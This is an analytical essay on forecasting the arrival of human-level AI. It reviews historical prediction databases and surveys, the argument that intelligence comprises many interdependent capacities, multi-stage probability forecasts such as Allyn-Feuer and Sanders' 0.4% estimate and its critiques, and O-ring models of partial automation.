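In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifetime, which gives little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

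Their most repeated conclusion, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, rather than whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. Armstrong then compared the groups again for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

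| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

A weaker form of the clustering remains, mostly among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future. AI Impacts suggests that such a collection can be expected to contain early dates because optimists are more likely to enter the field and publishers are more likely to print exciting predictions. Muehlhauser found that 41 of 65 predictions in a version of the database came from two sources, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists and one series of interviews. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992. Hardly any AI researchers published a date in the 1970s and 1980s, so the common joke that they have always promised success in twenty years doesn't fit those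 decades.

Muehlhauser also found sceptics at the height of the early optimism. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs answered Minsky's bets on future machines by asking, "how long do we have to wait?" Shannon thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. He also suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer whose components worked together in groups, with no single part having an easily described function. Modern neural networks work in much the same way.

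The best evidence of wider opinion is a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973. Only 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it would take longer. The respondents were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky, but most were still too optimistic, since 59% chose periods that ended by 2022. They answered in 1972, after several early hopes had failed, so they may have been more optimistic a decade before.

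### Which failures were about complexity?

Weak hardware explains more of the failure than the founders realised. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he wouldn't rule it out. That computer performed about 12,000 additions a second, so it would have needed more than 200 billion years to do the calculations used to train GPT-3. Simon's chess prediction failed partly for the same reason. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, without reproducing human thought, though the University of Alberta's *Computer Chess History* attributes the failure of Simon's prediction to the complexity of that thought. Modern forecasters who base their estimates on computing power already account for hardware limits.

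Lost funding explains less of the failure. The ten years Simon had predicted ended in 1967, six years before the British government relied on Lighthill's report to end support for AI at all but two universities. Cuts could have delayed the progress that Minsky expected by the 1990s, especially in neural networks, which lost most of their funding after he and Papert published a 1969 book criticizing simple versions of them. But computers of the 1970s couldn't have trained large networks anyway, and Nils Nilsson, a historian of the field, regards 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

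Simon's claim about problem-solving and Minsky's 1967 prediction are the strongest evidence that leading researchers underestimated complexity. Both men meant what they said, but they had seen programs do one thing well and missed the abilities that programs would need for everything else. Hinton's remark supports the narrower point that mastering one task can leave most of a job undone. The delay in self-driving is mainly evidence of how hard it is to handle messy conditions reliably.

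Experts have also predicted some advances too late. Levermore (2023) compared several years of progress with forecasts from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged that game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly than expected, but text generation and coding had advanced faster. Language was one of the major abilities that AI lacked in the 1960s. Developers eventually obtained it together with translation, programming and a good deal of general knowledge by training large networks on text. Someone who had listed those abilities in 1970 and allowed twenty years for each in turn would have predicted the first far too early and the last several decades too late.

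## What is the argument that intelligence consists of many interacting capacities?

The claim that early researchers underestimated intelligence is part of a broader argument against short timelines. No single author sets out the whole argument, but it has five steps.

1. Doing what people can do requires many different capacities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count ten.
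2. The capacities depend on one another, so a serious weakness in one limits the rest. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues for this, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith take it furthest.
3. Success with some capacities is weak evidence about the others. Hans Moravec supplied the best-known example, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, supply a theory.
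4. Forecasters pay most attention to the capacities that are easy to measure. This is Mitchell's complaint too.
5. Their dates are therefore too early. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, reach this conclusion from the difficulty of understanding the brain.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a very short version of the argument. It lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that reaching AGI will take as long as solving all six.

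### Counting the capacities

Psychologists have given people mental tests for over a century and analysed which scores rise and fall together. Most modern intelligence tests follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges the results in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a standard version with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including touch and smell, and made the rest into ten domains for scoring AI. Each domain is worth 10 points, and an AI that scored all 100 would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

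| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a fixed meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
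| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep what it learned in one session for the next, a limitation Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Their website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the total doesn't measure AI progress since GPT-5.

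The total also depends heavily on how one divides the 100 points. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an AI could earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing it learns, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, so an AI with neither could score at most 50%. The paper also leaves memory out of its measure of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting all ten scores.

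It is equally hard to say how many capacities there are. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency", the ability to learn from few examples, is a crude label for several interrelated abilities. People can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, pick up a new job, and work out a puzzle's rule from two examples, but it isn't obvious that these are the same skill. It is hard to dispute that people use many abilities, but a forecaster who multiplies together the chances of AI acquiring each one will get an answer that depends on how she divides them.

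### Do the capacities depend on one another?

Following a film requires vision, hearing and working memory at once. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. An ordinary average doesn't reflect this, because a high score in one domain makes up for a zero in another.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) therefore uses stricter averages. One of them, the geometric mean, multiplies scores instead of adding them, so an AI with 100% in one domain and 4% in another gets 20% instead of 52%. The paper's final measure averages the results over a range of such means, some even stricter. On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above GPT-5's published total.

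These figures depend on how Fourati treats scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each one with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing each zero with 1% instead would give 39%.

Fourati also imagines a future model that scores 30% for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%. Strong dependence between capacities is therefore a reason to expect overall ability to rise slowly until someone fixes the weakest capacity, and then suddenly, but forecasters can't use it to predict when that will happen.

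Developers can also work around a missing capacity, and Hendrycks and colleagues call such a workaround a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of its work. They think this is expensive and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Workarounds have been enough for shorter tasks. METR's 50% time horizon rose about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although both models scored zero for memory storage. But METR designed tasks that an outsider could attempt, so they are a poor test of whether an AI can use what it learned last month.

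In ARC-AGI-3, a more recent test, an AI explores unfamiliar, game-like environments and has to infer the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the model's performance depended on keeping track of its earlier reasoning. Engineers largely worked around that limit for this test without giving the model a general ability to learn from experience.

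Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a more radical view of dependence. She calls the idea that intelligence is all in the brain a fallacy. Neuroscience research links thinking closely to the brain's sensory and motor systems, and people understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors. She concludes that human intelligence is a "strongly integrated system" of emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that it isn't clear anyone can separate them.

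Even if she is right about people, machines may not need the same combination. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a talk by Mitchell, warns against hastily dismissing such features as human quirks, because any general intelligence might need them to some degree. Language models are evidence against the strongest form of this idea. They have no bodies and, as far as anyone knows, no desires of their own, yet GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

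Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is impossible. They regard the mind as a complex system, like the weather, whose many parts constantly change one another's behaviour. They say that nobody can write equations that predict such a system well, and that computers can only run what people can express mathematically, so a computer can't reproduce a mind.

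The weakness of this argument is that an AI doesn't have to predict or copy a mind to do the same work. A surgical robot would need to operate well, but nobody would need to predict what a particular surgeon would have done. Conversation is also unpredictable, yet developers built systems that converse fluently without an equation for how people talk. If Landgrebe and Smith were right, AGI would never arrive, so their argument does little to support a forecast of 2060.

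### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He explained this, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is much newer. Reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", works only because older, mostly unconscious sensory and motor knowledge supports it. People don't notice how hard it is to see or walk because they are so good at both.

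Mitchell uses the paradox to argue against the assumption that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. As a recent example of this mistake, she cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 claim that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Her examples of the hardest tasks for machines include making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded pavement and carrying on a conversation.

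Within two years of Mitchell's paper, ChatGPT could carry on a conversation. Moravec's explanation fits this better than her rule does. Talking feels effortless, so by that rule it should be hard for machines. In Moravec's explanation, difficulty depends on how long an ability has been evolving. Language is very recent compared with sight and movement, so it should be one of the easier abilities.

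The paradox matters most for milestones that include physical work. HLMI requires machines to be able to do a plumber's job, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would not have to. The paradox also doesn't determine how long a milestone will take to reach. Erdil uses it to argue for later dates, but Moravec published it the same year he predicted human-level AI by 2010.

### How much does one ability reveal about another?

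Mitchell also rejects the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. That assumption is the first-step fallacy, which Dreyfus described in the 1960s. She also sees it in announcements that IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 were steps towards general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that a single scale might fail to measure intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. There are so many of both that any formula for combining them into one number would be arbitrary. Because AI works so differently from a brain, they expect it to have what they call "strange intelligence", an unfamiliar mixture of superhuman abilities and surprising failures.

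For instance, a program that identifies objects in photographs under a huge range of conditions can fail when someone alters an image in ways no person would notice. Critics often take such mistakes as proof that the program has understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can infer much from a single result, whether it is a bizarre failure or a high IQ score.

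Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. She writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. She describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average, and several models did much worse.

One objection to this view is that a single training method has produced many abilities at once. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call progress "a tide that lifts many boats". Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten domain scores rose. But 10 of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Khoja and Hiscott attribute much of the improvement to support for images and audio, which OpenAI had to add deliberately. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve.

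Another objection is that scores on different tests tend to rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI abilities are highly correlated with the amount of computation used in training. Kwa and colleagues' finding that different models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks is consistent with this.

These correlations are good evidence about abilities that some models have and others lack. But if every model scores zero for memory storage, that score can't rise or fall with any other. The correlations therefore provide no evidence about abilities that every model lacks, which include the capacities that sceptics worry about most.

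They also concern differences between models, and a model can improve while remaining very uneven. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 article by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, noted that GPT-5.6 was working on unsolved mathematical problems but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where people reliably exceed 90%. That was still about 18 times the 0.43% its predecessor had scored three months earlier. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

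ARC-AGI-3 results from early 2026 would have correctly shown that an AI's mathematical skill is poor evidence of its skill in unfamiliar games, but they would have been a poor guide to how long AI would stay weak at those games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's organisers don't regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out much of the real world. An AI's success with one capacity is weak evidence about its present level at another, but it can be better evidence that the next model will improve.

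### What do forecasters measure?

Mitchell thinks names mislead people about what AI can do. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that researchers would call a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still found it convincing. Mitchell thinks the names of tests mislead people in the same way. An AI can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without acquiring the general skill the test is named after.

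This complaint also applies to the ten-domain score. GPT-5 earned full marks for planning by solving puzzles such as arranging flights between three cities, which is far easier than planning a clinical trial.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell describes other ways tests exaggerate ability. GPT-4 did very well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had seen the earlier answers. A program that classified skin lesions relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors more often include one when photographing malignant lesions.

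This is a convincing criticism of test scores, but many forecasters already allow for it. Cotra allowed for complexity in her estimated rate of algorithmic progress, and Lifland and colleagues no longer rely on time horizons alone. Forecasts based on the brain's computing power don't use test scores to set their computing requirement.

A forecast based on measurable abilities will be too early only if the unmeasured ones improve more slowly. There is some reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks, so an ability that forecasters can't easily measure is often one that developers can't easily train. For example, developers began targeting ARC-AGI-3 as soon as it existed, but nobody has an equally convenient test of running a hospital department.

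### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil's forecast of a technological singularity, a point at which machines surpass all human abilities. They argued that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that this understanding would have to grow at an accelerating rate to meet Kurzweil's date. They expected progress to slow instead, because the further scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake.

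Kurzweil replied in 2011 that the brain can't contain as much design as Allen supposed, because the genome has to encode that design. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each carrying two bits, for a total of about 750 million bytes. Much of that is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, only part of which concerns the brain.

The calculation gives an upper limit on how complicated the brain's initial design can be. The genome is far too small to specify the strengths of hundreds of trillions of synapses individually, so most of what an adult knows must come from development and learning. In principle, AI developers could likewise find a fairly compact learning method and rely on training for the rest.

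They may still not find the method soon, because even a compact design can take a very long time to find. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to get from the first neurons to human beings. A compact design can also be hard to understand, since a few simple rules can produce parts that interact in complicated ways.

The history of deep learning is a stronger reply to Allen and Greaves. Developers trained large language models without a deep theory of cognition, and they still can't fully explain how the models work. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it slows AI only if people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. They didn't have to for language, mathematics and programming, though they might for some capacity that current training methods fail to produce.

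### Does a late date follow?

Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, accepts the list of ten domains and the idea that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest part, but he expects AGI soon. He and Hiscott examined each gap in GPT-5's scores and asked whether closing it would take ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a change as large as the invention of the modern language model.

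They thought ordinary engineering could close almost every gap, because scores were already rising. On one test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. Their case is weaker for the gap in predicting how objects behave in the physical world. The best models did little better than chance at this, and the case rests only on an expectation that general progress would help. Memory storage was the only gap they thought would need a breakthrough.

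Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. If the total score kept rising at the rate it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, 30 points in 29 months, it would reach 95% in about September 2028. But the total can't pass 90% while the memory storage score stays at zero, so the forecast depends on a breakthrough in memory storage, and there is no way to predict its date from the earlier scores.

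Another reply concerns how far AI could eventually go. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, agrees that intelligence isn't one quantity and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But it points out that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees. AI could surpass people in the same way while keeping some weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people are more likely to stay ahead at some things, but this wouldn't necessarily delay milestones such as an Automated Coder, which AI can reach while it still has some weaknesses.

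These replies don't refute the claims that human work draws on many capacities and that strength in one is poor evidence of present strength in another. Capacities do depend on one another, but workarounds have weakened that dependence, and evidence from human minds may not apply to machines. The criticism that forecasters follow what they can measure is fair for simple extrapolations but less fair for forecasters who adjust for what the tests omit.

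Even if all four premises were true, they wouldn't show that current forecasts are too early. The argument also needs an estimate of how long the slowest essential capacity will take to develop, and a reason to think forecasters have allowed too little time for it. Khoja and *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* both describe continual learning as unsolved. Khoja thinks one breakthrough would probably be enough and may come within a few years, while the forum post treats the problem as basic science that nobody can schedule.

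## How much later does a forecast become when several capacities are all required?

If a job requires five capacities, an AI can't do it until it has the last of them. Any of the five may arrive later than expected, so the last usually arrives after the date a forecaster would give for each one alone. How much later depends heavily on whether the capacities tend to be late together.

### The latest of five dates

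Suppose that organising a clinical trial takes five capacities, and a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of having each one by 2035. If the dates are independent, the chance that AI has all five by then is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If one discovery supplies all five at once, the chance is 50%.

The truth probably lies in between, because some causes of delay, such as a shortage of chips, affect every capacity and others affect only one. Suppose each date follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of eight years. Each capacity then has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2027 and 2043. Suppose also that each capacity's delay is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and that both parts are equally uncertain. Any two dates then have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance that all n capacities arrive by 2035 is

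chance = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

The chance that all five capacities arrive by 2035 is one in six, or 17%. They do so only if the shared part runs early by more than the longest of the five separate delays. This is equivalent to drawing six random numbers from the same bell curve and checking whether one particular number is the largest, and each of the six is equally likely to be.

The joint median is the year by which AI has an even chance of having every capacity. If the five dates are independent, each capacity must be 87% likely by that year, because 0.87^5 is about 0.5. A bell curve's cumulative probability reaches 87% about 1.13 standard deviations after its centre, which here is nine years later, in 2044.

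| Correlation between dates | Five capacities: chance by 2035 | Five capacities: joint median | Ten capacities: chance by 2035 | Ten capacities: joint median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2044 | 0.1% | 2047 |
| 0.5 | 17% | between 2041 and 2042 | 9% | between 2043 and 2044 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 2038 | 31% | 2039 |
| 1 | 50% | 2035 | 50% | 2035 |

If the capacities' arrival dates are independent, requiring ten capacities instead of five makes success by 2035 about 30 times less likely but delays the median date for achieving all of them by only three years. A tiny probability of success by a given year is therefore a poor guide to the length of the delay. The delay also grows in proportion to the uncertainty about each date. If the standard deviation were 16 years instead of eight, requiring five independent capacities would add 18 years to the median instead of nine.

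### A forecast with ten requirements

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and that companies have deployed at scale. They listed ten events that must all happen for such AI to exist by 2043, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones occur.

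| Event by 2043 | Probability | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | Capability |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | Capability |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | Cost |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Capability and cost |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Chips and power |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Politics |
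| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Politics |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | War |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Pandemics |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | The economy |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

The second event is closest to the argument about missing capacities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that people spend 20 to 30 years learning skilled work by trial and error. A faster computer doesn't help an AI chef who must taste each soufflé before improving the next. An AI that learned only as fast as a person could therefore miss the deadline, even if its algorithms were as good as the brain's. In the Forum discussion of the essay, *transformative agi by 2043 is less than 1 likely*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that developers can run tens of thousands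 of copies at once and pool what they learn, which he thought would shorten the process at least tenfold. Sanders accepted that parallel practice helps where a computer can simulate the task, but thought that costly real-world feedback would still slow learning, as it had with self-driving cars.

Most of the ten events have little to do with capacities. The two clear capability events and the robots have a combined probability of 14%. Even if all three were certain, the other seven would reduce the chance to 2.8%. The 16% for running costs lowers the total more than any other estimate. It assumes that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. Christiano objected that, by this standard, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tasks.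 Sanders said that lowering the brain figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points, which would still leave the total below 1%. The 0.4% therefore mostly reflects a forecast about the price and supply of computing, rather than evidence that intelligence has many parts.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many readers suspected that the essay's method would make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky had already named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his account of it. Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination, all of which Trump survived.

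Yudkowsky objected to how people choose the numbers. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every stage is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. But people tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can push the total towards zero by adding stages. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, and ten stages must average 93% to give even odds. People also update too little when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged Trump's chances in the later primaries by what he believed before the contest, instead of by what he would believe after watching Trump win for months. There may also be ways to reach the goal that skip a stage.

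Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection about adding stages, and concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they used almost the same list to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 and got 41%, so a long list doesn't have to produce a low estimate. Removing all five derailments would also raise the 2043 figure only to about 1%. These are good replies to the claim that they padded the list, but don't show that the individual numbers are right.

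The criticism about conditional probabilities is more serious. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did adjust for success at earlier stages. Their 46% for chip production, for example, is much higher than the figure they would give without assuming progress towards AGI. But a commenter on the Forum noticed that their risk of war came largely from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If chip production has already grown massively, Taiwan probably matters less. One author called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate might rely too heavily on where factories are today. Another commenter made a similar point about depressions, for which the essay uses a historical rate of about 10% in 20 years. That rate might not apply to an economy in which AI already does a large share of the work.

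Christiano also thought the essay counted some evidence twice. It treats the slow progress of self-driving cars as a sign both that algorithms are inadequate and that learning will be slow, while also holding that computers lack the power to match a brain. Any one of these problems could explain the delay by itself. If weak algorithms were the whole reason, fixing them would make slow learning much less likely, and the 40% estimate would be too low.

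Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they chose generic steps that don't depend on a particular algorithm. Their only firm assumption about the route to AGI is that it will run on conventional chips from expensive factories. Christiano objected that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. He compared their method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 3% instead of the correct 50%. He acknowledged that their estimate for running costs already allows for software much more efficient than the brain, but he saw the same problem elsewhere. For instance, a very capable AI might manage with today's robot bodies, while a weaker one would need much better bodies.

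Sanders replied that the essay uses conditional probabilities, but that doesn't answer the objection, because someone can correctly calculate the chance that all five quantities are above average and still be answering the wrong question. His reply on robots was better. He argued that plenty of people would control a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly any company employs them to do so, which suggests that the robots' bodies aren't good enough.

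Another commenter tried to add the missing routes. He argued that if war can set back progress, an international race could restore it, and so could an economic boom or an expensive AGI that made scientific breakthroughs. Giving each a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 raises the total from 0.4% to 14.2%. One of the authors agreed that including such events was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

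But almost all of the 14.2% comes from the three new guesses, and the commenter noted that at 1% each these events would bring the total only to around 3%. The method also has its own bias. A post on the same forum, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes the opposite of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which a long list of alternative routes makes an event look too likely. For example, ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%.

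Jefftk defends breaking a forecast into stages, even though Yudkowsky called his cryonics estimate a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Businesses use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and he says it does much better than a single guess. But those businesses have watched thousands of visitors go through each stage, and nobody has yet observed an AGI project do the same. The essay's list helps show where forecasters disagree, but its 0.4% figure depends too much on doubtful conditional estimates to be treated as a measured probability.

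### The weakest step in production

Economists have a similar model for work in which every step matters. Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the economist David Autor's explanation that the failure of any one step makes the whole process fail. In its simplest form, the model multiplies the quality of every step:

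output = maximum output × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is between 0 and 1 and they are multiplied together, so output as a share of its maximum can't exceed the lowest q. Ord's model of long tasks also multiplies probabilities, in this case the chances of getting through each minute without failing.

Suppose an AI does four of a job's five steps at 90% quality and the fifth at 20%. Multiplying the qualities gives 0.9^4 × 0.2, or 13% of the maximum output. Improving all four strong steps to 99% raises output only to 19%, while doubling the quality of the weak step raises it to 26%. If a person does the fifth step at 95%, output is 62%, and improving the AI's four steps to 99% raises it to 91%. The same improvement in AI therefore adds 6 percentage points without the person and 29 with her. This illustrates Autor's point that the remaining human steps become more valuable as the automated steps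 improve.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker can concentrate on the tasks that aren't automated. Someone who used to divide a 40-hour week equally among five tasks can spend all 40 hours on the last one and do it better. In their model, a company may have to automate several tasks together before automating any of them is profitable, so adoption can come in jumps even when AI improves smoothly. Workers' income can rise while automation is partial. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks depend on one another, the usual measures of its exposure to AI, which average over those tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

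The order of the steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) suggests that two jobs with the same share of exposed steps could gain very different amounts from AI. A worker can hand over three AI steps as a single block if they come in a row, but if they alternate with human steps, she has to hand work over and take it back each time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), which applies the O-ring model to whole teams, the best strategy for replacing workers never replaces the one in the middle.

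These models are theoretical, and none gives a date for AGI, but they explain how AI could improve steadily on most of a job's tasks for years without replacing the people who do it.

### When people fill the gaps

A missing capacity delays full automation until AI acquires it, but it may not delay large economic effects, because people can supply it in the meantime. In the example with five independent dates, AI has an even chance of having all five capacities by 2044. If people can supply any one of the five, AI needs only four, and it has an even chance of having them by about 2039. If people can supply any two, AI has an even chance of having the other three by 2035.

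By the same arithmetic as in the radiology example, AI that does 80% of a job's hours at almost no cost lets the same staff produce up to five times as much, and AI that does 95% lets them produce up to 20 times as much. Sanders used this arithmetic to argue for caution. He wrote that if AI automated half the work at OpenAI, its 400 or so employees could do the work of 800, which he didn't consider path-breaking. When another commenter replied that cheaply automating half of all work would have immense economic value, Sanders agreed, and said AI would probably have such value well before it met his definition of transformative AGI.

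People can fill a gap only if they can do their part separately. If a supervisor has to spend a further 30% of the original hours checking the AI's work, the fivefold gain in the first example falls to twofold (1 ÷ 0.5). Human help is also of limited use when the slow step isn't labour, such as waiting to see whether patients in a trial survive. And it can't bring forward a milestone like HLMI, which by definition requires machines to work unaided.

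### Do the capacities run late together?

The correlation between capacities matters more than their exact number. In the table, requiring five independent capacities delays the joint median by nine years, and requiring ten delays it by twelve. At a correlation of 0.9, the delays are only three and four years. A sceptic therefore gains little by showing that intelligence has ten parts instead of five unless the parts also arrive for largely separate reasons.

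The main exception is when forecasters expect one capacity much later than the others. Suppose four capacities have medians of 2035 and the fifth has a median of 2050, with the same spread as before. If the dates are independent, the joint median is about 2051, only a year later than the median for the fifth capacity alone. The forecast then depends mainly on the fifth capacity, and the number of other capacities and their correlation matter little.

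The relevant correlation is between the dates when the capacities arrive. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but that doesn't show whether a five-year delay in learning on the job would also mean a delay in planning. A shortage of computing power or a general failure of current training methods would delay both, but planning might not be delayed if the problem were that learning on the job needs an invention of its own. One critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described their requirements for algorithms, learning, cost and robots as facets of a single trend, which would make the correlation high. Robots fit that description least well, because better software doesn't by itself improve motors and joints.

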